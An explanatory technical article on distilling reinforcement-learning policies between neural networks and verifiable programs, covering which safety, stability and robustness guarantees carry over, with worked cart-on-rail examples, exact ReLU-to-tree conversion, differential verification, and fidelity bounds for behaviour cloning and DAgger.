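# Distilling Policies Between Neural Networks and Verifiable Programs: Which Guarantees Survive

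## Policies, programs and what a guarantee is about

A policy is a rule that maps the situation an agent is in to the action it takes next. Thermostats, autopilots and game-playing programs all run one. Some policies are neural networks, which are functions with many numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts. They can learn demanding tasks from experience, but it is hard to prove things about them. Other policies are decision trees, short programs or classical control laws, which are easier to analyse but often perform worse. Policy distillation trains or synthesises a student policy of one kind to reproduce the behaviour of a teacher policy of the other kind.

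Distillation lets researchers train a neural network, which learns well, and prove properties of a program, which is easier to verify. But a proof applies to one policy in one setting, and copying a policy usually shows only that the original and the copy behaved alike in the situations tested.

### States, actions and return

The standard model of a decision task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the policy picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and the policy receives a numerical reward. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write the model as ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩, which stand for the states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. In cart-pole, a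 common test problem in which a moving cart must keep a hinged pole upright, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the action is a push on the cart. Control engineers call the environment the plant and the policy the controller.

A simpler task is enough for the definitions here. A cart stands on a rail, x metres from the centre, and falls off if it goes more than 2 metres to either side. The action u moves it directly, so the next position is x + u.

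The return is the discounted sum of rewards from now on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that γ keeps an endless sum finite and favours early rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17. Expected return averages this sum over the randomness in the environment. Discounting can also make a distant accident barely affect the return. At γ = 0.95, a penalty of 1,000 for a crash 200 steps away lowers today's return by about 0.035.

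Each policy also has a state distribution, which is how often it visits each state when it runs. Each action affects the next state, so two policies that differ slightly can visit quite different states.

### Networks, trees and control laws

Here is a complete neural policy for the cart on the rail, with two hidden units:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, -x)
u  = -0.5*h1 + 0.5*h2
```

It computes u = −0.5x, so it halves the distance to the centre at every step. Practical policy networks often have the same ingredients, with hundreds or thousands of units stacked in layers. Each "max" has two cases, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, each with its own linear formula. Having so many combinations lets networks express complicated behaviour, but a proof has to account for them all.

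A decision tree for the same cart has three cases in all:

```
if x > 0.5:      u = -0.5
elif x < -0.5:   u = 0.5
else:            u = 0
```

A decision tree can also be read from top to bottom as a rule list. Trees can in principle represent complex policies, because they can grow as large as the task needs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) chose trees in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* for this reason and because their rigid structure suits existing verification tools.

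Industry's workhorse is the PID controller, which reacts to the present error, its running total and its latest change:

```
error = x - target
total = total + error
u = -(a*error + b*total + c*(error - last_error))
```

(The running total and the last error then count as part of the state.) With a = 0.5, b = c = 0 and the target at the centre, this becomes u = −0.5x, the same function the little network computes. A piecewise-linear controller generalises the idea: it divides the state space into regions and applies a separate linear formula in each. Strictly, a network built from "max" units is also piecewise-linear, and it differs from the controllers people call verifiable mostly in the number of pieces.

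### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a proved statement with four parts: a property, the policy that has it, a model of the environment, and the assumptions under which the proof holds. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists the inputs to formal verification as a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. It also recommends that designers identify the assumptions the proof needs, preferably ones the system can monitor while it runs. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes E, M ⊨ P, meaning that system M satisfies property P in environment E, and includes the assumptions in E. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a safety guarantee relative to a world model and a specification.

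With the tree above, the cart never goes beyond 2 metres, provided that the next position is exactly x + u, the cart starts within 1 metre of the centre, and the sensor reports the true position. If any part of this claim changes, the new claim may be false.

- Property: ask that the cart settle at the centre. From 0.3 metres the tree outputs 0, and the cart stays at 0.3 for good.
- Policy: substitute a student that matches the tree everywhere except between 0.90 and 0.91, where it outputs +1.2. The two agree on 99.5% of the starting interval, yet a cart that starts at 0.90 is off the rail one step later.
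- Environment: add wind that can shift the cart by up to 0.6 metres per step. Against a correction of 0.5, a steady wind gains 0.1 metres a step and can carry a cart from 1 metre over the edge at step eleven.
- Assumptions: let the sensor stick at −1. The tree then outputs +0.5 every time, and a cart that starts at the centre falls off on the fifth step.

The time horizon is part of the property, and it is easy to overlook. In the windy version, "safe for ten steps" can be proved, but "safe for ever" is false. A real example is cart-pole, where Bastani and colleagues proved a tree policy safe for the first ten steps, and *VESPA* (2026) confirmed that result but found unsafe states at later steps.

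### Properties of the policy and properties of the loop

Some properties concern the policy alone, but most that matter in practice concern the closed loop, the policy and the environment running together. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, define the loop by two alternating equations, in which the controller computes its output u from the current state and the plant then computes the next state from that state and u. Marzari and colleagues call analysis of a single decision step-wise and analysis of the loop multi-step. They point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small effects accumulate.

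Expected return is a property of the loop, and an average. If a policy almost never crashes, its return can be excellent.

Safety over all time requires that, from every allowed starting state, the state stays outside the unsafe set at every time t ≥ 0, so even a rare violation means the property fails.

A loop is asymptotically stable if every trajectory that starts within some region around the target, called the region of attraction, converges to the target. Textbook definitions usually also require trajectories that start close to the target to stay close to it. The law u = −0.5x is both safe and asymptotically stable, but the tree on the rail is only safe.

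Local robustness is a property of the policy alone, so checking it requires no model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues call a policy ε-robust at a state s₀ if it picks the same action at every state whose coordinates each differ from those of s₀ by at most ε. The tree is 0.2-robust at x = 0.3. For policies with continuous actions, such as u = −0.5x, requiring the same action is too strict, so the definition is changed to bound how much the action can change.

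Temporal logic expresses requirements with more structure in time by adding operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and eventually visit the break room. Where the environment is random, the useful quantity is often the probability that a trajectory satisfies the formula. Suppose each gust on the rail pushes the cart exactly 0.6 metres, left or right with equal probability. A cart that starts 1 metre to the right then falls off within eleven steps only if all eleven gusts blow rightward, a chance of 1 in 2,048. Over unlimited time, a long enough run of gusts in one direction occurs with probability one, so the probability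 of staying safe forever is zero.

Readability is a different kind of property because nobody has a theorem for it. Wing notes that some desirable properties, including transparency, may not be formalizable. In *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a learned scheduling policy includes a rule that favours the jobs with the most work remaining if a weighted sum of five features is positive. A reader can trace which features pushed the sum up. The paper bases its case for readability on the form of the program and leaves studies with human readers to future work. Even someone who can read a program easily can miss the state in which it fails.

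### Three ways to prove something

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver takes a logical formula about numbers and looks for values that make it true. To prove a property, one gives the solver the property's negation. Any values it finds are a counterexample, and if it establishes that none exist, the property holds. For the tree on the rail, the negation is that some x between −1 and 1 has a next position outside that interval. No such x exists, because a cart above 0.5 lands between 0 and 0.5, a cart below −0.5 lands between −0.5 and 0, and a cart in the middle does not move. Questions about several steps need a copy of the policy for each step, an encoding that *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) calls intractable when the policy is a large enough network. Even three cases per step make 59,049 conceivable paths over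 ten steps, though a solver can discard many of them early. Nonlinear physics adds a further difficulty. Bastani and colleagues replaced the cart-pole equations with a linear approximation, so their proof is about the approximation rather than the original equations.

An inductive invariant extends a one-step safety check to all future steps. It is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves once it enters. The one-step check above shows that the interval from −1 to 1 is such a set when the tree controls the cart, so the cart is always safe. Without an invariant, one usually computes outer bounds on where the system can be after one step, two steps and so on. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, notes that the errors in such bounds compound, which limits the method to finite horizons. Control theorists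 often express an invariant as a barrier certificate, which is a function that is low on the starting states and high on the unsafe ones, with a proof that no trajectory can climb from low to high. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) states a theorem that a system is safe if and only if a slightly more general kind of certificate exists, but finding one is hard.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system is stable. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in the region, and strictly decreasing as the system moves. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) compares it to stored energy, which keeps falling along nearby trajectories and so brings the system to the target. For the law u = −0.5x, we can use V = x². Each step halves x and so divides V by four, which drives the cart to the centre from any start. Under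 the tree, the cart stops at x = 0.3, so V stays at 0.09. Any other V would also stay constant there, so none can prove the tree stable.

### Verifiable is not yet verified

A class of policies is "verifiable" if existing tools can often determine whether a policy in that class has a given property. A particular policy is "verified" once someone has shown that it has the property under a stated model of the environment. A verifiable policy may still turn out to be unsafe, and a neural network can be verified directly if it is small enough or the question is simple enough.

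Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can decide, for every neural controller, whether the control loop ever reaches a given set of states, even when the plant only adopts the controller's output as its new state. Their proof builds a network that simulates a two-counter machine, a minimal computer for which the halting problem is undecidable. They had earlier built the same machines out of decision trees whose tests only compare one variable with a constant, so using a tree does not make every question about unlimited time decidable. Checking a single step does take less computation with a tree, and with a good invariant, that check is enough to prove a property over unlimited time.

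For networks, even the single-step problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Many tools therefore compute outer bounds on the network's output. If the bounds exclude every unsafe action, the proof is sound. Otherwise, the policy may still be safe, but the tool has to split the region into smaller pieces and try again.

### Directions of transfer

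Extraction produces a tree, program or other symbolic policy from a neural network. People want it for verification and readability, and because searching directly for a good program is often difficult. Bastani and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on model compression, attribute the success of networks to easier training rather than greater representational power. If that is right, a good tree may exist even where no one can train it from scratch, and a network can help find it.

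Neural imitation trains a network on the outputs of a program or control law. Some control laws solve an optimisation problem at every step, which can be too slow for the hardware, whereas a network computes its output in a fixed number of operations. The network can then be trained further with gradient methods, which most programs do not allow. The original controller may come with a proof, but whether any of that proof applies to the network is a separate question.

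*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a scheme in which an algorithm improves a policy in neural form, projects the result onto the nearest program it can find, and repeats the process from that program. The aim is to keep the network's ease of learning while ending with a program. A verified program can also run beside a network as a shield, a check that replaces any action that could lead outside a proved safe set.

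## Equivalence and proved closeness: when a proof carries over

Suppose someone proves a program safe and then trains a network to copy it. A tempting argument runs:

1. The program is safe.
2. The network resembles the program.
3. So the network is safe.

A proof about the program carries over to the network if, at every state in the program's inductive invariant, the network's action differs from the program's by no more than the proof's margin. People usually compare the two only on sampled states, which does not establish this condition.

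### A worked example

Take a system whose state is a single number s, and write s' for the next state:

```
s' = 1.1*s + a
```

With no control (a = 0), s grows by 10% a step. The program a = −0.6s gives s' = 0.5s, so the state halves at each step. Let the safe set be |s| ≤ 1, and let the system start anywhere in it. The safe set is then an inductive invariant, since halving a number between −1 and 1 keeps it in that range.

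A student could copy the program but add 0.8 to the action whenever s is between 0.90 and 0.91. The two policies would agree on 99.5% of the safe set and differ by 0.004 on average. But from s = 0.90, the program moves to 0.45, while the student moves to 1.25, which is unsafe. A hundred test states drawn uniformly at random would all miss the faulty strip 61% of the time. A neural network can easily have a fault like this, because four "max" units can build a similar bump with steep sides instead of vertical ones.

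Something similar happened with the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that learned binary arithmetic. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reports that the network handled random numbers 100 times longer than its training examples, but later tests showed that it failed on sums with long carries. Random numbers rarely produce long carries, so random tests rarely reveal the fault.

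Suppose instead that the student has uniform error ε, meaning that its action is within ε of the program's everywhere in the safe set. Its next state is s' = 0.5s + e for some error e of size at most ε, so |s'| ≤ 0.5 + ε. The student therefore never leaves the safe set if ε is at most 0.5, which is the margin of this proof. The guarantee fails for larger ε. For example, a student that adds 0.6 at s = 1 moves to 1.1.

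### Why the repaired argument works

A safety proof has margin m if, at every state in the invariant, every action within m of the program's action leads to another state in the invariant. If a network has uniform error at most m on the invariant and starts inside it, every action it takes keeps it inside. The network may follow a very different path from the program, but it never reaches a state that the error bound doesn't cover.

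A bound that covers only the states the program visits is too weak. If the system above starts within 0.1 of zero, the program never leaves that interval. A student with an error of 0.2 there can go from 0.1 to 0.25, where nothing is known about its error.

Some safe programs have no margin. The law a = −0.1s gives s' = s, so the system stays where it started and is safe. Starting from zero, a student that adds 0.001 to the action at every state leaves the safe set in about a thousand steps. Other disturbances also reduce the margin. If wind can push the state of the first system by 0.3 per step, only 0.2 of the original 0.5 remains for the student's error.

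Samples can yield a uniform bound if there is also a proved limit on how fast the difference between the two policies can change. With samples 0.01 apart and a limit of 2 units of action per unit of state, the error between samples can exceed the error at the nearest one by at most 0.01. This method does not work for the bump, because its sides are so steep that the limit would be enormous. The number of samples needed also rises quickly with the number of state variables, and the same spacing over four variables takes about 1.6 billion.

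Uniform closeness is sufficient but not necessary for safety. The law a = −1.6s differs from the program by as much as 1, twice the margin, yet it gives s' = −0.5s and is just as safe. A less restrictive test is whether the proof allows the network's action. Here the allowed actions at s run from −1 − 1.1s to 1 − 1.1s. At s = 0.90 the upper limit is 0.01, and the student with the bump outputs 0.26, so it fails the test.

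*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) turns this test into a theorem for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. It starts from a proved contract that consists of an inductive invariant and a condition every action must meet. A verifier then searches for a state in the invariant where the network's output breaks the condition. If no such state exists, the control loop is safe for any number of steps. The verifier checks one network decision at a time and does not have to simulate the physics, because the contract's proof already covers it. The network mainly reuses the invariant from that earlier proof.

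### Safety can survive when stability does not

The program in the worked example is asymptotically stable, since repeated halving brings the state to zero. A student with uniform error ε adds a new error of at most ε at each step while the earlier errors halve, so the total error is at most ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + … = 2ε. The student is therefore guaranteed only to settle within 2ε of zero. This bound is exact, since a student that always adds 0.1 comes to rest at 0.2, where 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2.

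The Lyapunov function V = s² always decreases under the program, but under the student it is certain to decrease only when |s| > 2ε. The stability proof therefore breaks near the target, because the error it tolerates is proportional to the distance from the target and falls to zero there. Stability would survive if the student's error were at most c|s| for some c < 0.5, since then |s'| ≤ (0.5 + c)|s|. This requires the student to be exactly right at zero and increasingly accurate near it, so any constant offset in its output, however small, breaks the condition.

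Robustness bounds also loosen. If a disturbance of the input changes the program's action by at most k, and both the original and disturbed inputs lie where the error bound ε holds, the student's action changes by at most k + 2ε. For a sensor error of 0.01, the program's action changes by 0.006. With ε = 0.1, the student's action is only guaranteed to change by at most 0.206.

A drone example in *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) has the same pattern. The drone flies on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles, and a network with 1,000 hidden units replaces A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm. One network reached an accuracy of 1.0 on its training data and another 0.9995, or one error in 2,000. The verification tool ran each network on all 10,000 combinations of drone position and goal position, stored the answers in a table, and checked the table together with a model of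 the grid. It proved that the drone never flies into an obstacle with either network. For the first network, it also proved that the drone always reaches its goal unless the goal is inside an obstacle. It could not prove this for the second network, which could repeat a useless action forever and leave the drone where it was.

The tool checked each network from scratch rather than carrying these results over from A\*. The method is exact because there are finitely many inputs, and the computation it needs depends on the number of possible inputs rather than the size of the network. No such table can list every case when the states are continuous.

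### Converting a network exactly into a tree

If ε is zero everywhere, no margin is needed. Exact conversion achieves this for ReLU networks, whose units compute max(0, x). A unit is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. States with the same active units form a region with flat sides, and the network applies a single linear formula throughout that region. A tree can find the right region for a state by testing one unit after another.

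Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, whose later version carries the title *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees*, illustrate this with a tiny network. It has two inputs, one hidden unit and three possible actions, and the action with the highest score wins:

```
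h = max(0, x1)
scores = (0.001, 0, h)
action = index of the highest score (lowest index wins ties)
```

The equivalent tree first splits on whether the hidden unit is active, and then on which score is highest:

```
if x1 <= 0:         action = 1
elif x1 <= 0.001:   action = 1
else:               action = 3
```

In a deeper network, whether a second-layer unit is active depends on the first layer. The tree tests the first-layer units first, and once their states are fixed, the test for the second-layer unit is again a linear inequality in the original inputs. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) computes this inequality by multiplying the weight matrices along the path, with the inactive units set to zero. The resulting tests combine several inputs, as in 0.3x₁ − 1.2x₂ > 0.4, whereas an ordinary decision tree compares one input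 with a constant. Trees with such tests are called multivariate or oblique.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind, with a linear formula at each leaf. Chang and colleagues prove the same for controllers that choose the highest-scoring action. Monke and colleagues extend the construction to convolutional and recurrent networks. For hidden units with curved responses, they have to approximate the curve with straight pieces, so the equivalence is only approximate.

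Equivalent policies share every property that depends only on inputs and outputs. The environment responds to actions, so two policies that always choose the same action produce the same trajectories from the same start (or, in a random environment, the same distribution over trajectories). They therefore have the same return, safety, stability and robustness, and they fail in the same cases. An engineer can verify the tree and deploy the network, as Chang and colleagues propose.

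In practice, the network and the tree must break ties in the same way, and their arithmetic must match. Chang and colleagues assume the first condition. The second matters because the equivalence holds for exact real numbers, but computers round, and the tree's pre-multiplied weights can round differently from the network's layer-by-layer calculation. Very close to a boundary between two actions, that difference can change which action is chosen.

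Properties that depend on the form of the policy, such as readability, do not transfer. Monke and colleagues warn that their trees may be too complex to understand, so they summarise each tree by how much each input contributes to the output.

### How large the trees become

If every unit split every branch, the tree would double in size with each unit. The algorithm in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) has this exponential growth. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) describes how M units can represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves, because the branches share their weights. A network can therefore be a very compressed form of a tree, which exact conversion expands to full size.

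Many activation patterns can never occur, however. Before splitting on a unit, Chang and colleagues solve a small linear program to see whether the unit can be both active and inactive within the current region. If only one case is possible, they skip the split. The saving comes from geometry, since n straight cuts divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, far fewer than 2ⁿ when n is large. The formula in their proof gives these worst cases for their controllers:

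| Task | Layer sizes | Leaves if every unit splits every branch | Worst case with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2, 1, 3 | 8 | 8 |
| MountainCar | 2, 32, 32, 3 | about 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1,119,364 |
| CartPole | 4, 8, 2 | 512 | 326 |
| CartPole | 4, 8, 8, 2 | 131,072 | 53,138 |

The first row is the tiny network above, whose actual tree has three leaves. In the MountainCar task, an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. Every conversion took less than 60 seconds.

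For a fixed number of inputs, layers and actions, the bound grows polynomially with the width of the hidden layers. The number of inputs appears in the exponent, so the result is compatible with the NP-completeness of network verification. Two or four inputs are manageable, but an image has thousands, and Monke and colleagues report that scaling problems may still arise with their algorithm on image tasks.

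Converting the networks to trees made verification faster, but it remained difficult. Chang and colleagues first tried to prove with a single solver query that the car in MountainCar reaches the top of the hill in time. The query took more than 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps with the tiny network and beyond 64 steps with its three-leaf tree. On CartPole, neither form could be verified beyond 10 steps within that limit. They then computed outer bounds on the reachable states a step or two at a time. With this method, verifying the trees was up to 21 times faster than verifying the networks on MountainCar and up to twice as fast on CartPole. The tree removes the hidden units from the solver's problem, but the problem still includes the environment's behavior over many steps.

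Exact conversion can also produce a program. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) trains a policy as a ReLU network, then converts it into an equivalent oblique tree, so this step adds no imitation error.

A proof that an extracted controller is equivalent to an expert program does not automatically cover the network the controller came from. Papazov and colleagues train small recurrent networks on records of what an expert program reads, writes and does, and then extract finite-state controllers from the networks. They prove that the controllers follow the expert's algorithm exactly, for inputs of any length, in binary and decimal arithmetic and in the simulation of Turing machines. Extending the result to the networks themselves requires further assumptions about the networks' stability, which they support with experiments.

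### Proving that two networks are close

When exact equality cannot be achieved, one can try to prove a bound on the uniform error. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) studies this for pairs of ReLU networks, such as a network and a pruned copy with some of its weights removed. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by less than ε at every input in the set. They are Top-1 equivalent if their highest-scoring output is the same at every input in the set. For policies, ε-equivalence suits continuous actions and Top-1 equivalence suits discrete actions.

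Both problems are coNP-complete, so they are as hard as verifying a single network. Practical tools again rely on outer bounds, but bounding each network's output separately and then subtracting gives very loose bounds on the difference. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, the outputs of max(0, x) and max(0, 1.01x) lie in [0, 1] and [0, 1.01]. Those ranges alone allow a difference anywhere from −1.01 to 1, although its size never exceeds 0.01.

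Differential verification follows the difference itself through the layers. It starts at zero, because both networks receive the same input. If x₁ and x₂ are the values entering a layer in the two networks and W₁ and W₂ are the weights, then the new difference is

```
W1*x1 - W2*x2 = W1*(x1 - x2) + (W1 - W2)*x2
```

When the weights are nearly equal, the second term is small, and the difference stays small as long as the layers do not amplify it too much. ReLU cannot enlarge the difference in any unit. Teuber and colleagues represent the possible differences with zonotopes, which are flat-sided, symmetric shapes that pass through linear layers without losing precision. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives the extreme case of two copies of one network, where the differential method bounds the difference at exactly zero, while separate analyses accumulate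 error.

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, checked ε-equivalence a median of more than 10 times faster than other tools in eight of nine comparisons, and 4.5 times faster in the ninth. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, it was typically more than 300 times faster than α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier.

These gains depend on the two networks having similar weights. *SimCert* (2026), a method for compressed networks, relies on the same similarity. Pruning and rounding the weights preserve it, but a student trained from scratch may compute nearly the same function with entirely different weights, and a program has no weights to match. To compare a network with a program, one can instead use an ordinary verifier to check, for each branch of the program, whether the network's output ever differs too much from that branch's formula. In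 the worked example, the verifier searches for an s between −1 and 1 at which the network's output differs from −0.6s by more than 0.5.

*SimCert* also offers probabilistic certification. A statement that holds for most inputs cannot replace the uniform bound in a safety argument, because the student with the bump would pass any test that requires 99% agreement. *MUC-G4* (2025) uses incremental verification to check compressed networks for properties of the form "if the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q". If P describes the invariant and Q describes the actions that the proof allows, this check is sufficient for the safety argument without any measure of closeness.

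Discrete actions are harder for the differential approach. If each action's score differs by at most 0.1 between the two networks, they are guaranteed to choose the same action only where the first network's best action leads by more than 0.2. At a boundary between two actions the lead is zero, so even a tiny difference in scores could change the choice. Teuber and colleagues found that differential reasoning did not help with Top-1 equivalence, and they argue that this limitation would affect any way of representing the bounds. They propose a weaker property that requires agreement only where the first network is confident. For this property, their tool certified 327% more queries than α,β-CROWN.

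For a policy, that leaves the states near the boundaries uncovered, but disagreement there may be harmless. In the example of the cart on the rail, the tree pushes left when x is above 0.5 and does nothing in the middle. A student that moves this threshold to 0.6 is not Top-1 equivalent to the tree, but it is as safe, because between 0.5 and 0.6 it leaves the cart where it is, within the invariant from −1 to 1.

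## Agreement on sampled states and what it implies for return

Proving that two policies are close in every state takes a lot of computation, so most work on distillation instead measures fidelity, the share of sampled states on which student and teacher choose the same action. High fidelity limits how much return the student can lose, but it does not transfer a safety proof from one policy to the other. The limit on lost return depends on how long the task lasts, which policy visited the sampled states, and how much a single mistake can reduce the return.

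A fidelity score alone can be a misleading guide to return. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, extracted decision trees from a network that plays Pong with a perfect score of 21. Two of the trees they compared had equivalent fidelity, but one averaged a return of 21.0 and the other, trained only on games the network had played, averaged −7.6. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot learning, likewise reports that low validation loss does not guarantee success at the task.

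### The performance-difference identity

V(s) is the teacher's expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a once at s and following the teacher from then on. The teacher's advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the expected gain from deviating once. A deterministic teacher always picks the same action in a given state, so the advantage of that action is zero. Other actions usually have negative advantages, but an action better than the teacher's has a positive one.

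The performance-difference identity states that

```
return(student) - return(teacher)
  = expected sum of γ^t * A(s_t, a_t) along the student's run
```

To derive it, note that Q(s, a) is the expected value of r + γV(s'), where r is the reward and s' the next state. On average, then, A(s_t, a_t) equals r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). Multiplying by γ^t and adding up the steps gives

```
  r0    + γV(s1)  - V(s0)
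+ γr1   + γ²V(s2) - γV(s1)
+ γ²r2  + γ³V(s3) - γ²V(s2)
+ ...
= (r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + ...) - V(s0)
```

Every V term except V(s0) cancels. The remaining rewards give the student's return, and V(s0), averaged over starting states, is the teacher's return. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) traces the result to Howard (1960) and Kakade and Langford (2002).

In the cart example, suppose the reward is 1 for each step that begins on the rail and 0 once the cart has fallen, with γ = 0.99. The tree never lets the cart fall, so V is 100 from every allowed start. The faulty student from the first section outputs +1.2 between 0.90 and 0.91, which makes the cart fall after a single reward of 1, so the advantage there is −99. If the starting position is uniformly random between −1 and 1, the cart starts in that strip 0.5% of the time, and it never enters the strip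 later. The return gap is therefore 0.005 × 99 = 0.495, less than half a percent of the tree's return.

The same return gap also equals the sum of the student's advantages for the teacher's actions, taken along the teacher's run. For each mistake, this sum counts all the return the student goes on to lose, including through its later mistakes, whereas the sum along the student's run counts only the return that would be lost if the teacher took over right after the mistake.

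### A bound from fidelity alone

Suppose all rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. Returns then lie between −R_max/(1−γ) and R_max/(1−γ), so no single advantage is worse than −2·R_max/(1−γ). Suppose also that the student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of the states it visits, with step t weighted by γ^t. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), and agreement costs nothing, so

```
return gap ≤ ε * 1/(1-γ) * 2*R_max/(1-γ) = 2*R_max*ε/(1-γ)²
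```

With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and 1% disagreement, the bound on the difference in return is 200. Every return in this task lies between −100 and 100, so the difference can never exceed 200 and the bound adds no information.

A student can lose that much. The first step carries 1 − γ, or 1%, of the total weight, so a student whose only error is its first action agrees with the teacher on the other 99%. If that action leads into a trap where the reward is −1 at every step from then on, while the teacher would have earned +1 at every step, the student's return is 200 lower than the teacher's.

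As a fraction of the largest possible gap in return, the bound is ε/(1−γ), the disagreement rate multiplied by the effective horizon, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. At 0.1% disagreement, the bound falls to 20, a tenth of the largest possible gap. At γ = 0.999, even 99.9% fidelity guarantees nothing about return, because the bound equals the largest possible gap.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes every disagreement causes the largest possible loss of return, when in many states several actions are about equally good. Some extraction methods therefore weight the training states by how much return a mistake there would lose. Where the model of the environment is simple enough, one can compute the return gap exactly instead of bounding it.

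### Why small errors compound

Behaviour cloning trains the student to copy the teacher on states from the teacher's own runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse tasks that last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. If the student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of the teacher's states, its expected total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the teacher's run contains Tε disagreements on average, and each can add up to T to the total cost, since the student may never recover.

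The teacher's runs contain only states that the teacher reaches, so one mistake can take the student somewhere it has no training data. Its error rate there can be far above ε, and it may fail to recover. Ross and colleagues trained a student to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planning algorithm with full access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the data never showed how to escape from right beside one. Mario often got stuck there when the student played, and training on more data from the planner did not help.

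They also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the growth is easy to calculate. The arithmetic is the same as for a student that must keep repeating a bit but flips it with probability ε at each step. With ε = 0.01, the student makes an average of 10 mistakes in 1,000 steps if it is given the correct previous bit each time. When it runs on its own output, one flip makes every later bit wrong until the next flip, and the average rises to 475.5 mistakes, little better than guessing.

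### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' remedy. It collects the teacher's actions at states the student visits:

1. Run the teacher and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Train a student on the recorded pairs.
3. Run the student and record the states it reaches. In early rounds the teacher can choose some of the actions, so that a poor student does not fill the data with irrelevant states.
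4. Label each of those states with the action the teacher would have taken there.
5. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train the next student on the whole set.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then keep the student that performs best in validation.

The method needs a teacher that can label any state. Labeling states is laborious for a human, but a network or program can simply be run on them.

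Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. A student with error rate ε on its own states then has an extra cost of at most uTε. The proof is the performance-difference identity for a fixed number of steps, with each disagreement costing at most u. For T = 1,000, where no policy can cost more than 1,000 in total, the two bounds compare as follows:

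| Error rate ε | Cost of one mistake u | Plain copying, T²ε | DAgger, uTε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100 | 0.1 |

At ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the bound for plain copying is ten times the worst possible cost, while DAgger's bound is 1% of that cost. This advantage depends on being able to recover from a mistake. Where one wrong step is final, as on a cliff edge, u can be as large as T, which makes the two bounds equal.

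The two columns also measure ε on different states. For plain copying, ε is the error rate on the teacher's states. In DAgger's full guarantee, which adds a constant to uTε, it is the error of the best single policy in the student's class on the states from all rounds together. A small tree may match the teacher well on the teacher's states but poorly on this wider set. The guarantee also needs a no-regret learner, one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues meet this requirement by exactly minimising a strongly convex loss. Ordinary decision-tree learning picks one split at a time and does not find an exact minimum, so the theorem does not directly cover it.

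Their experiments still support the idea. In a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, a student trained only on a human's laps kept falling off, however many laps it learned from, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the student no longer fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In the Mario game, the student trained with DAgger eventually learned to free Mario when he got stuck at obstacles, because those positions entered the training data.

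### When the horizon drops out

For more than a decade, researchers took the T² in the bound as a reason to prefer DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behavior cloning can do much better if it minimises the logarithmic loss. At each step, this loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability the student gave to the teacher's action.

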